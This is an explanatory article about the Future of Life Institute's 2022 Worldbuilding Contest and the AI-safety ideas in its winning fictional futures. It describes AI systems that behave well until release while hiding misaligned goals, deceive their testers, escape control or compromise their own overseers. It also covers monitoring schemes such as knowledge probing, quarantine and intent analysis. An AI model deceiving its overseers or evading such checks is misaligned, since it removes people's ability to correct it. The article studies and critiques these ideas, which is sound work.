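# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest: the winning and finalist entries and the futures they described

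## What the contest asked for and who won

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. FLI is a US nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It asked teams to describe a 2045 in which very powerful AI had existed for several years and life was going well. According to FLI's summary page, *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams took part, with 352 members in 44 countries. Twenty teams became finalists, and in 2023 FLI interviewed the creators of eight of the worlds for a podcast series.

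Worldbuilding means constructing a fictional world in enough detail to set stories in it. Anthony Aguirre, executive vice-president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), used Star Wars as an example when he introduced the idea in the podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that world, faster-than-light travel is easy and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people, and the events of the films have to fit these facts. The contest applied the same method to the real world.

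Two more terms recur in all the entries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas narrow AI does one kind of task. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, gave entrants a slightly stronger definition of AGI, as AI at least as good as a human at every task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article on the contest in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, illustrated the failure of alignment with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a factory AI turns all the world's matter into paperclips because making paperclips is its objective.

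### Why FLI wanted hopeful futures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a reputation for warning about human extinction. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, FLI described that work as only half of its mission. The other half is to see that the technologies it warns about benefit all life on Earth. The post said FLI wanted the contest to help people think more positively about the future and to produce ideas for its own policy work. FLI also hoped to meet collaborators from outside its usual circle, especially artists and writers, and to improve how it talks about risk.

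FLI's argument for the last of these was that vivid pictures of disaster, such as those in dystopian films, can make people react to the mere possibility of a bad outcome without asking how probable it is. They may then turn against the technology as a whole. FLI did not think reassurance would solve this, because hearing how much can be done to limit a danger gives people no reason to accept any danger at all. People need to know what the technology would be good for, and FLI admitted that too little thought had gone into what a good future with AGI might contain.

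FLI had gotten policy ideas from fiction before. At its Augmented Intelligence Summit in 2019, some 40 or 50 people built a future world under rules much like those of the contest. According to Aguirre, they came up with AI assistants that owe their users a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that doctors and lawyers have to act in a client's interest. Two published papers grew out of the idea. Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that new institutions proposed by contestants could likewise "become actual policy efforts".

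### The ground rules

Every entry had to accept seven facts about its world:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China hold a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- There are still problems, but no major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
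- The world is not dystopian, and its prospects are good.

Within these limits a world had to be "plausible" and "aspirational". Aguirre explained that a plausible world should be internally consistent, obey the laws of physics and use technology that could believably exist by 2045. FLI told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction and that they need not keep to the most probable scenarios. An aspirational world, in Aguirre's words, is one "that we would like to inhabit". Such a world could still include conflict and hardship, and Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum, "We're not trying to push utopia."

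FLI specified the state of the world in 2045 for two reasons. One was to direct the entrants' effort. Because the contest took peace and a balance of power as given, teams had to work out how people had kept AGI from leading to war, rather than whether it would. FLI considered this the problem that governments would soon face. It explained this reasoning in an edit to the launch post that January.

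The second reason was methodological. One of the organisers responsible for the rules told a reader of the launch post that they had kept much of the world familiar in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and had wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". The organiser conceded the rules were arguably conservative about how much AGI would change. At the time, Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave roughly a 20% chance that the step from AGI to something far more powerful would take longer than 60 months. So the organisers knew they had set the contest in a slower future than most forecasters expected.

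Aguirre acknowledged that this was difficult for entrants. AGI would let machines do most intellectual work and greatly increase productivity, yet the geopolitical map of 2045 had to look much like that of 2022. He considered it part of the entrants' task to explain how both could be true. Yelizarova said FLI chose 2045 because most people alive today could expect to see it, and because writers can reinvent almost everything in a more distant future.

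### What an entry contained

Each entry had four parts, which FLI wanted to fit together. For example, a story might show how an institution explained in the answers worked in practice.

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045. For each year, teams had to give at least two events, such as an invention or a treaty, and one data point, such as a change in GDP. FLI accepted timelines with fewer than 23 years but put them at a disadvantage in judging, and it disqualified any with fewer than ten years.

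The contest also asked for two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person somewhere in the world through a single day in 2045. Aguirre thought the stories were what made the method worthwhile. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car, rather than just predicting that such cars will exist, has to decide who owns it and whether it spies on its passenger.

The third part was a set of answers to fourteen prompts listed in the launch post. Each answer had to be under 250 words, except that teams had 500 words to explain who made national decisions in the US, the EU and China, and how AI had changed that. Teams also had to explain how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, how it had avoided arms races, and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest or many were of similar strength. Other prompts covered the distribution of wealth, as measured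 by the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality), and the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Teams also had to describe a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, an important technology other than AI, changes in how countries govern new technologies, one transformed sector of the economy, and a trend in how people find fulfilment. Two prompts covered which human rights the US and a second country respected better than in 2022, and which they respected worse.

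The fourth part was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, video or piece of music. The team had to make it after the contest opened, and anything with a running time could last at most five minutes.

### How FLI chose the winners

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research organisation that competed, reported that about 500 teams or individuals registered and 144 finished. FLI then reviewed the entries and passed the best to a panel of judges, according to *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), which was written during that process. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit concerned with future technologies, named its president, Allison Duettmann, as one of the judges.

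FLI announced the twenty finalists in mid-May and put their worlds online. For about a month, anyone could read them and send in comments, which the judges were to use in ranking the finalists. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June but announced them on 30 June. The next day, the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) congratulated "Mako and all the FLI Worldbuilding Contest Winners".

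FLI advertised prizes of "$100,000+" at launch and "up to $100,000" on its summary page, while IEEE Spectrum reported up to $140,000. The launch post listed a first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each. The judges could also give up to five extra awards of up to $2,000 each, for a total of at most $70,000. To encourage teamwork, FLI offered larger teams more money, with double for a team of five. Doubling every prize gives $140,000, which is very probably where IEEE Spectrum's figure came from. That would be the maximum, and the amount FLI owed depended on the size of the winning teams.

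### The prize-winners

The table lists the eight worlds that FLI later featured in its interview series, along with each team's location where FLI or the team's institution gives it.

| Place | World | Authors | The world in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | To Light | Mako Yass (New Zealand) | Evidence of what an unsafe AI would do brings governments together, and an AI-designed pill ends most disease |
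| 2nd | Peace Through Prophecy | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich, Holly Oatley | Governments make wiser decisions with new forms of voting and with markets that forecast events |
| 2nd | Crossing Points | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hampshire, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt, Nicole Oxton (UK) | People whom designers of technology used to overlook get a say in AI |
| 2nd | Core Central | John Burden, Jessica Bland, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Beba Cibralic, Clarissa Rios Rojas (UK) | A supercomputer under Antarctica directs a worldwide network of AI administrators |
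| 3rd | AI for the People | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White, J.R. Harris | Randomly selected citizens make laws, and AI lets people communicate with animals |
| 3rd | Computing Counsel | Mark L, Patrick B, Natalia C | AI advisers help people decide, while advertising and ad-filters fight until the old internet collapses |
| 3rd | Hall of Mirrors | – | Narrow AI wears away any shared sense of reality, yet daily life stays fairly calm |
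| Probably 3rd | Digital Nations | Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley, Tracey Kamande (Kenya) | People join nations online, and AGIs grow up in nurseries like children |

FLI planned two second prizes but ended up with three worlds in second place. In its interviews, it introduced Peace Through Prophecy and Crossing Points as second-place entries. Core Central also came second, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, where part of the team worked. Third place for Digital Nations is an inference from the number of prizes. The original prize list had eight places in its top three ranks, and FLI's trailer for the interviews mentioned "the eight winning entries". If the additional second prize replaced one of the five third prizes, four third prizes remain, and Digital Nations fills the last of them.

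Most of the winners came from outside FLI's usual circle, as it had hoped. Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer". White is best known as a co-creator of the Occupy Wall Street protests, and his teammates were a scholar of rhetoric and a comic artist. The Kenyan team consisted of a start-up adviser, an aid worker and the co-founder of a science-learning platform for schoolchildren. The clear exception is Core Central, whose team belonged to two Cambridge research centres, one of which, CSER, works on the same dangers as FLI.

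Some of the worlds have more than one name. Yass's is called "To Light" in the interview series, and "Bridging Demonstration" and "A Safe Path" elsewhere. The Cambridge team's world was called "Meraki" when the team announced its prize in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Its later title, "Core Central", is the name of the AI system at its centre. During the public feedback stage, people referred to the finalists by number. Wagner did this in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, where he recommended his rivals' work along with his own. World 88 is Peace Through Prophecy, 165 is Digital Nations, 262 is AI for the People and 281 is To Light. He describes World 313 as the work of seven people with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk, which fits Core Central, and World 429 as one where narrow AI remakes everything, which fits Hall of Mirrors.

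That leaves twelve finalists, for whom FLI had planned ten fourth prizes. The Millennium Project announced that its entry, number 468, was in the fourth-place group and that its video had drawn more than 1,000 visits. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, another finalist, worked alone and imagined an AGI linked directly to nearly every human brain. FLI did not include either world in its interviews, which Guillaume Riesen hosted and FLI released between 5 September and 17 October 2023. Each episode carried a notice that the ideas were not positions FLI endorsed.

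## How the worlds kept AGI from causing a catastrophe

FLI left entrants to explain how AGI had arrived in their worlds without causing a catastrophe. Four of the winning teams attributed this mainly to how people tested, released or built AGI. In all four worlds, AGI exists by 2040, as the ground rules required.

### Asking an AI what it expects

Mako Yass entered the contest partly because people said nobody could meet its rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about "To Light", his first-place world, he said he had previously seen no solution to the geopolitical side of the problem and could only hope that AI companies would do the right thing.

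Yass bases his world on an assumption he calls "the naturalness of agency". If companies keep training more powerful systems, he expects that one of the systems will quite suddenly start making its own decisions and plans. By then people may be unable to turn it off, and they will not get a second attempt. Yass is less confident than science fiction writers that robots of roughly human ability will live among us for a long time first. He thinks AGI far beyond human ability will probably arrive about four years after self-driving cars.

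Yass also expects such a system to have the wrong goals unless people do extra work to prevent it. *Appendix to a safe path*, an essay he posted while a finalist, compares the problem to teaching a small child never to cross a road without an adult. The rule suits the child but would badly hamper an adult who still obeyed it. An AI could likewise keep a goal that fitted an early stage of its training. Later training might not correct this, because performing well until release would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then be poor evidence of the AI's goals, so Yass proposed examining its knowledge.

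He called the proposal a Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting" for short. It has four steps:

1. Researchers learn to decode the format in which the AI stores its knowledge.
2. They find the process by which the AI asks and answers questions internally, and use it to insert questions of their own.
3. They ask what the AI expects to happen after its release. For example, would anything like humans still be walking around 100 years after it got unmonitored internet access?
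4. If the answers are alarming, they take them to world leaders as evidence of a danger that already exists.

The first step relies on facts that any capable AI must know. Suppose researchers find unknown symbols with the relations "A is B", "C is B" and "A is D C". As they map more relations, only one reading fits, in which A is the sky, B is blue, C is the ocean and D means "above". Mathematically, they are searching one enormous network for parts with the same shape as parts of another, such as a database of common-sense facts. Yass noted that this seems computationally hard, and he did not know whether an AI's knowledge would be legible at all. Neuroscientists are a long way from decoding the knowledge in a human brain, though a computer's memory is much easier to copy and search.

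Yass wanted the questions to bypass the parts of the AI that handle language, because he thought those were the most likely to lie. So researchers might have to ask about humans without using the word "human". In one of his sample questions, a probable human is defined as a place with calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton and certain other chemicals around it. The AI has to predict how many of these there will be in the solar system in 1,000 years. (Bone mineral is a calcium phosphate, so this definition would need correcting.) Another question is whether Earth will lose most of its mass, which could mean that the AI had mined it for materials.

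Researchers could prepare and automate much of this before AGI exists, which Yass hoped would shorten the dangerous period in which people have AGI but no way to align it.

### From a frightening answer to a global alliance

In "To Light" the plan works. Companies that may be close to AGI first coordinate through a Human Alignment Taskforce, and an open-source toolkit lets researchers run the test. Once they have frightening answers to show, governments join the effort and form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). Every institution that does advanced AI research must belong to it, and all the major powers take part. It has campuses in Taiwan, a centre of computer hardware research, and in neutral New Zealand. Its members work together in highly secure virtual spaces and eventually build an aligned AGI.

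Virtual reality helps to hold the alliance together in Yass's timeline. By 2037, the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, wearing a headset the size of ordinary glasses. People can meet someone from a rival organisation as easily as a colleague, and Yass hoped this would make it hard for organisations to stay separate enough for an arms race. He also relied on inspectors to expose secret AI projects, but noticed only just before the deadline that this would expose every other secret technology programme too.

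The timeline also includes harsher kinds of security. In it, machines that intercept unregistered drones misfire and kill 593 birds. Yass listed this among the jokes in his entry, but he had a serious reason for including it. He wrote that assassination would be "functionally legal" if cities could not reliably stop such drones.

The plan could fail before AWSAI builds anything if the first laboratory to get a frightening answer does not report it, or if leaders do not act on what they see. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that researchers already have a strong incentive to report, since a misaligned AI would kill them along with everyone else, but he conceded that organisations do not always act on such incentives. He suggested vast public funding for alignment programmes inside every AI research organisation. If leaders did not act, Yass wrote only that readers should come back to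 him, as he "might have something for it".

AWSAI must also decide what goals to give its AGI. In the timeline, a convention agrees on a way to combine everyone's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass admitted that he never stopped laughing at this line, but he wrote it because he would rather encourage a quick compromise than predict endless conflict and help cause it. This leaves a large gap in the plan, because an AGI cannot pursue what people want until someone decides how to handle their disagreements.

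### What the test can reveal

Yass wrote in *Appendix to a safe path* that his method "is not a reliable test for alignment". His entry had accidentally implied that it was, and FLI let him correct it.

A frightening answer from an AI might describe a change that people wanted. If the AI expects far fewer human bodies in the future, people may have chosen to take another form, or to have fewer children for the sake of the climate. Yass could not think of a question that would distinguish drastic changes people wanted from those they did not, which is why he chose the word "cataclysmic" over "catastrophic". He feared that leaders who learned to forbid every drastic change would shut humanity out of its best possible futures. An AI might also deceive its testers with a reassuring answer, and Yass said he did not know how to prevent this.

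He replied that the test can be useful without being reliable. It only has to show clearly, some of the time, that releasing an AGI could put the world on a frightening course that people have not obviously agreed to. Yass thought this would be enough to make governments act. A reassuring answer would not mean an AGI was safe to release, and researchers would still have to find better questions first.

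In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yass said he expected his test to become the same project as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers can now read some of what a model represents internally, which is part of what he needed. But these readings can be incomplete or wrong, and researchers have found it difficult to fully explain a large model's mechanisms.

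This is well short of decoding everything an AI knows and questioning it about the next century. By Yass's standard an imperfect tool could still be valuable, since one clear warning might be enough. But unreliability is a bigger problem for the political part of Yass's plan than for the technical part, because governments would have to trust a warning enough to give up an arms race, and they would have good reason to doubt a reading that might be mistaken.

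### Life after alignment in "To Light"

The first product of AWSAI's success to reach the public is Brightmoss, a pill that prevents most diseases, greatly extends life and partly reverses mental ageing. Dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. The pill functions as a living organism inside the body, and Yass chose a gentle name so that fewer people would find this sinister.

Some people still refuse Brightmoss. They call the pill "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus, because early reports noted a superficial resemblance between the two. Brightmoss never has the side effects they fear, but many people die because they believe it does. One of Yass's two short stories is about people who refuse the new technologies and live in simpler communities closer to nature. Nobody forces them to change. Yass thought a good future had to leave room for them, but he considered each of their deaths a tragedy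 and saw persuading them as the main problem left in his world. He also told the Future of Life Institute that very few people probably live this way, which he felt his entry had not made clear.

They also refuse "tempering", which gives a person's mind a tougher physical form, much as tempering toughens metal. Afterwards, only injury can kill someone against their will. Yass meant it as a refinement of mind uploading, but he doubted that a brain could run on anything like today's computers and had no concrete idea how the process would work. In his timeline, tempering takes more than four years to become free for everyone. He later called this delay a "complete goof", given how much wealth and skill the tempered could put into the effort. Some people go on to live in huge structures around the sun, and every human receives an equal share of humanity's future resources.

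The AGI, which Yass named Peace, does not remain a separate ruler. As it takes in the wishes of every human, each person becomes in some sense part of it, until it is less a single agent than a force that reconciles what people want. Yass saw no conflict between control by AI and control by humans, because an AGI acting in people's interests would hand control straight back to them. But he came to doubt that it could give everyone equal weight, since it might need the power to overrule people who loved to cause suffering, or a small faction able to destroy everyone else.

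### Keeping the only AGI in quarantine

In "Hall of Mirrors", almost nobody is trying to build AGI, so no worldwide alliance is needed. The main author was Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, helped him judge what readers would accept, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and the music.

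Their world has a single AGI, Siren, which the AI laboratory DeepMind keeps under heavy quarantine. Siren composes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens even the people who listen to the music and checks on them afterwards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview, Vassar said that Siren has no broader influence "by design". He thought the world would end almost immediately if Siren had more than the tiniest amount of influence.

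Other organisations have little reason to build a rival, because computing is expensive, AI has become too political to attract much funding, and ordinary AI satisfies most people. The team's "narrow" systems are much broader than a chess program. Vassar described them as successors to GPT, competent at most intellectual tasks and able in theory to replace all white-collar workers, though most people keep their jobs. The public hardly notices the difference between these systems and AGI, which Vassar thought was probably part of why nobody outside DeepMind pays for AGI research.

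The same systems divide people into media bubbles with incompatible views of reality. Children explore the world through whichever commercial or open-source products they encounter first, and these gradually draw them into one bubble or another. The largest bubble is Chinese and strongly neo-Confucian. Its machines watch people closely and help them show proper gratitude to their parents. Vassar guessed that the second largest might be the hundreds of millions of people caught in pornographic worlds under a kind of AI mind control. Many others grow old in care homes where AI gives them a kinder and more tasteful version of events.

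Daily life is nevertheless calm and comfortable. Energy is practically free, travel is cheap and medicine is better. Vassar imagined that AI therapists would help office workers recover from office politics, so drug overdoses would kill perhaps a third or a quarter as many of them as in our world.

Vassar himself called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop so fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly than in his entry. He also considered the world very unstable, simply because it contained one AGI. Keeping Siren's interests narrow and the public's attention elsewhere would work only for a time, and "sooner or later" people would need something more permanent, which the entry does not provide. The safe outcome also depends on DeepMind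 being right that music from an AGI is harmless. Vassar meant the two stories, in which one person helps to produce such music and another hears it, to point to the danger that it is not.

### Raising AGI like a child

"Digital Nations", an entry from a Nairobi team, did not assume that an AGI had to be kept at a distance. The host of a Future of Life Institute interview introduced it as a third-place winner. In its world, systems like ChatGPT may become capable of almost any task, but only computers modelled on biological brains can become truly humanlike. Team member Conrad Whitaker said in the interview that current systems could only recombine their training material, and he doubted that an AI given everything written up to 1905 could come up with general relativity. Progress since then has made this distinction harder to defend. Whitaker also said he would not bet on the particular computer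 design, which the team had included because the story needed some invention to get started.

The results are "digital persons" with rich inner lives. People raise them in digital nurseries, and how they do this keeps the world safe. Digital persons whose keepers control them too tightly grow up stunted or even suicidal. The successful ones are free to explore, argue with humans and each other, make mistakes and learn from them. Whitaker reasoned that open disagreement is the best way to correct errors, and that suppression leads an AI to rebel, just as it does a schoolchild. Digital persons who grow up well feel something like a child's respect for the humans who raised them. They also advance moral knowledge, for instance by resolving a dilemma with a third option that people like better than the original two.

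Riesen, the interviewer, asked what the team would think if a strict and oppressive upbringing turned out to produce better digital persons. Whitaker said he would have to look into it, but found it hard to believe. The weakest part of the team's answer is its assumption that a brain-like AI would respond to kindness and freedom much as a human child does. Even if it did, plenty of children with good upbringings still do harm as adults. Human society survives this because no adult is much more powerful than all the others, but an AGI might be. If digital persons needed an upbringing, people could at least have some time to notice one going wrong.

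Some digital persons go on to found their own countries. A digital nation is a political community without territory, which can issue passports and its own currency. The first is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom that most of its people have to leave because of rising seas. The United Nations recognises it as a state even though they no longer live there, and other online communities then seek the same status. Whitaker expected no clear line between a digital nation and a powerful club, and thought people could belong to several and leave when they liked. A few months after the team wrote this, Tuvalu, another Pacific island state, announced a similar plan.

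In the team's video, Tracey Kamande plays Mama Akili, a digital person who invites viewers to join her nation. Whitaker stressed that Mama Akili has to persuade people to join, and they are free to refuse. That freedom is the main check on AGI leaders in this world.

### Making AGI scarce

In the Bristol team's world, "Crossing Points", AGI is less dangerous because there is so little of it. The Future of Life Institute (2023) lists it as a second-place entry, but in the recording Riesen calls it a third-place winner, which would fit FLI's original prize list better.

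AGIs in this world need so much computing power that only governments and large companies can afford to run them, and a United Nations consortium regulates them heavily. The US and the EU consult AGI "oracles" that predict the results of policies. Other people may watch AGIs debate philosophy on television, but they deal with them only in a few defined settings. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview, Vanessa Hanschke (the institute also gives her surname as Hampshire) compared this to how people relate to the state or the economy. She thought that people who picture AI everywhere forget that it runs in data centres and uses a lot of energy. ChatGPT, which she considered nowhere near AGI, had reportedly cost $100 million to train.

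Everyone else uses simpler AI, and the team was more interested in the people these tools fail. In one story, an Indonesian grandfather has a very advanced healthcare system that still does not recognize his dialect. Developers record so much data about people that those without any face discrimination when they try to immigrate. The "HUMen", short for "heavily unplugged men", reject the technology altogether, and their most extreme members turn to terrorism. Team member Elaine Czech said that radical groups often reveal where society is failing people. In "Crossing Points", the HUMen's complaints lead to a serious debate about who owns personal data.

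The team did have one AGI help keep the peace directly, by deciding where to put stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries. The AGI foresees that countries could fight over control of it, so it creates a virtual war space where they compete for shares in the right to update it. Czech compared this competition to sports betting and hoped it would give human aggression a less harmful outlet.

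Both safeguards have a weak point. A consortium can monitor a few giant data centres, but if AGI became cheap to run, the consortium would have to monitor far more people, some of whom would never ask its permission. The virtual war space works only if the losing country accepts the result, even when it has a real army and control of a system that directs world trade is at stake. The AGI also designed the rules for changing it, so people would have to trust it before they could use those rules to correct it.

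## How the worlds were governed and how wealth was shared

In "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, government improves first, and this makes safe AGI possible. The three doubted that present governments could recognise a danger and act on it together. Without that ability, a frightening test result or a United Nations consortium is of little use.

### Government by forecast

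Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, pointed to covid-19 as evidence for this doubt. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades and cheap countermeasures existed, yet most countries responded badly. Some people who worry about AI hope to bypass governments by having researchers build an aligned superintelligence first, then use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Wagner called this "a decent Plan A", but thought it might fail if many organisations had AI of similar strength. Better government was his Plan B, and he thought different people could work on the two plans at the same time.

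In the team's timeline, the improvement starts almost by accident. In 2024, China encourages its local governments to automate administration with AI. Most provinces do little more than move services online, as Estonia has done. A few let AI models adjust tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on future events, so prices serve as forecasts. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens will sell for about 70 cents when traders think the event is 70% likely.

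The US goes furthest with this idea. Americans still elect Congress, but it no longer passes laws or budgets directly. It debates an index of how well the country is doing, which combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise or lower the index. If they expect it to raise the index, it passes automatically, as long as it is easy to understand, respects people's rights and meets a few other basic requirements.

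The economist Robin Hanson proposed this kind of system and named it futarchy. In the usual design, one market forecasts the index if the law passes and another forecasts it if the law fails. If the forecasts are 104 with the law and 101 without it, the law passes. The organisers then cancel all bets in the second market, because nobody can find out what the index would have been without the law.

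People would still fight over the choice of index under futarchy, since whoever chose it would shape every law. The system would also be subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A government could raise GDP or survey scores without making anyone's life better. A reader of Wagner's post cited in reply Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), which advised the effective altruism community not to spend resources promoting the system.

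The team's world also used liquid democracy, in which each person may vote directly or lend their vote to someone else. A voter who knows little about fisheries could lend their vote on that issue to a marine biologist and still vote directly on schools.

Wagner thought reformers concentrated too much on prestigious institutions and should also try radical experiments on a small scale. His world has charter cities, mostly in Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia, with enough legal independence to test their own regulations. They are modelled on Próspera, a real settlement in Honduras. Virtual reality lets people work from anywhere, so surfers, heavy-metal fans or members of a religion can also settle together in small towns called "affinity cities". The first arrivals are paid through assurance contracts, which bind each person only if enough others sign up.

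Local governments help pay for libraries, parks and small businesses through quadratic funding, usually with money from taxes on land value. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A library gets $10,000 if 100 people give it $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives it $100. A real town would have to scale these payments down to fit its budget, but popular projects would still get far more than those with one rich supporter.

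Reforms spread because cities and countries copy rivals whose economies are growing faster. Each reform also makes the next one easier. Once the US has good prediction markets, for instance, it might replace the electoral college with a national popular vote because of their forecasts. China gives its provinces more freedom, and provincial governors come to dominate the Central Committee. The EU is more cautious, but Brazil, Indonesia and other countries adopt some of its open-source institutions.

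Governments might plausibly copy each other's reforms for the sake of growth, but that favours reforms with quick results. An agency good at preventing rare disasters may do nothing for growth until a disaster comes. The scenario from Wagner's team depends on the same reforms making countries both richer and wiser about AGI.

### The Flash Crash War and the Delhi Accords

Even with these reforms, governments in "Peace Through Prophecy" spend most of the 2030s taking over AI laboratories and neglecting alignment. In 2038 this nearly causes a war. American and Chinese military AIs on either side of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive positions, and each response leads the other side's AIs to recommend further escalation. For about a day, both countries believe the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. The team called this the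 Flash Crash War, after the 2010 stock market crash in which automated trading systems reacted to one another.

None of the AIs involved had the wrong goals, but the scare makes AI safety an urgent concern for leaders and the public. Prediction markets and AI policy analysts help governments see that they have to solve alignment, and in 2040 the governments adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge the leading laboratories into a single Alignment Project, whose research teams try different methods and look for flaws in each other's work. They also nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and protect nuclear command systems from attack. By 2045, anyone can use AI of nearly human ability over the internet. Slightly superhuman AGIs work under strict limits in areas such as medical research, and the most advanced designs stay in secure laboratories.

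Wagner used an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to explain why rival superpowers would agree to this. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", anyone might be poor, so everyone has a reason to protect the poor. Wagner thought AI could put countries in a similar position, because the future might be so strange that no government could tell whether it would win, or even what winning would mean, and every country would lose if humanity died out. An agreement to share the gains would then work like insurance. The Delhi Accords also cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, so a country has less to lose by not coming first.

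This argument works only if governments recognize how uncertain they are about who will win. A government that believes it has a clear lead has much less reason to insure itself against losing. Uncertainty can also make a race worse, because neither side can rule out that the other is about to win. In the team's timeline, the superpowers keep racing until they almost go to war, so fear probably brings them together as much as the veil of ignorance does. The cap on growth may also weaken the competition that spread good government.

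Wagner did not expect the real world to be so lucky, and thought futarchy and similar ideas would need deliberate support. He thought even the civilisation in his story might fail to align a superintelligence. He also conceded that better government takes a long time to achieve, so it might help a lot in 2070 but not by 2030. In his timeline, 16 years pass between the Chinese campaign and the Delhi Accords, and truly superhuman designs appear only a few years after that.

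### A central AI with local branches

In "Core Central", the Cambridge team's world, governments gradually transfer their administration to an AI. In CSER's summary, this AI, also called Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, deep under a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs Continental and Regional Cores, and specialised Cores for different parts of society. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, and most people rarely notice them. Avatars deal with the public instead. They often have bodies and cheerful personalities, and many work as teachers, doctors, therapists or diplomats.

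Team member John Burden told the Future of Life Institute that such a system would have to delegate. Messages take time to travel between distant computers, and the wait would be "almost agonizingly slow" for a very fast AI. So local Cores make many decisions while they exchange information with the centre. Burden got the idea from octopuses, which have much of their nervous system in their arms. His colleague Lara Mani said local Cores also made political sense because different regions might need very different things.

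The local Cores have more freedom to choose their methods than their goals. Riesen, the interviewer, asked what they would do when countries' interests conflicted. Burden was not sure, but said the system might make unpopular decisions to nudge people towards unity. Riesen also asked about a Core that decided it would rather make beautiful music. Burden thought it might get a new job, but he wondered how anyone could be sure that a Core that had drifted from education to gardening would not drift "from gardening to murder". Core Central would probably remove a Core that got out of control, much as doctors remove a cancer.

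Governments adopt the Core system voluntarily because it raises living standards, and those that hold out see their neighbours do better. The EU, South America and Africa also integrate more closely, at first for trade. By 2043 every government uses the system, and in 2045 countries are about to vote on whether to merge under a world government. Burden expected small countries to gain influence and dictators to lose it, but he was still unsure how he felt about the pressure on countries to join. Once a country depended on the Cores for its hospitals and schools, leaving would be very hard.

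Burden chose to have only one AGI because two might fight. Even if both wanted to help humanity, a small difference in their values could lead to a power struggle with people caught in the middle. But with only one AGI, no comparable system could resist Core Central if it went wrong, so almost everything depends on its alignment.

In the team's timeline, several AIs get out of control early on, and funding for alignment research rises enormously from the late 2020s. Developers later base AGI on the general structure of connections in the human brain and learn to do "intent analysis", which reveals how an AI plans to achieve its goal. To show why the plan matters, Burden cited a story by the video-maker Tom Scott in which an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of removing unlicensed music ends up removing songs from people's memories. Anyone who saw that plan in advance would stop it. Burden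 admitted that nobody yet knows how to do this kind of intent analysis, and that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions.

A UN agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation monitors the finished system. It has about 10,000 human staff, who work with parts of the AI. Its Alignment Corroboration Officers, some of them human and some Avatars, make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. Burden pointed out that the agency can only keep an aligned system aligned, so it depends on developers having got the original goals right. The agency is also less independent than most inspectors, because an AI founded it and the Avatars on its staff take instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check.

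Core Central collects a lot of personal data to make its decisions. Burden assumed that people could opt out, and that differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide individuals, would protect those who did not. But people who opt out may get fewer benefits than those who share their data. He also hoped that the system could avoid Goodhart's law by considering many measures at once. This might help, though some of what people value may be impossible to measure. In one of the team's stories, people campaign for local AIs that are less intelligent but independent of the Cores. Burden left their demands to be dealt with after 2045.

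### Lawmakers chosen by lot and advisers for everyone

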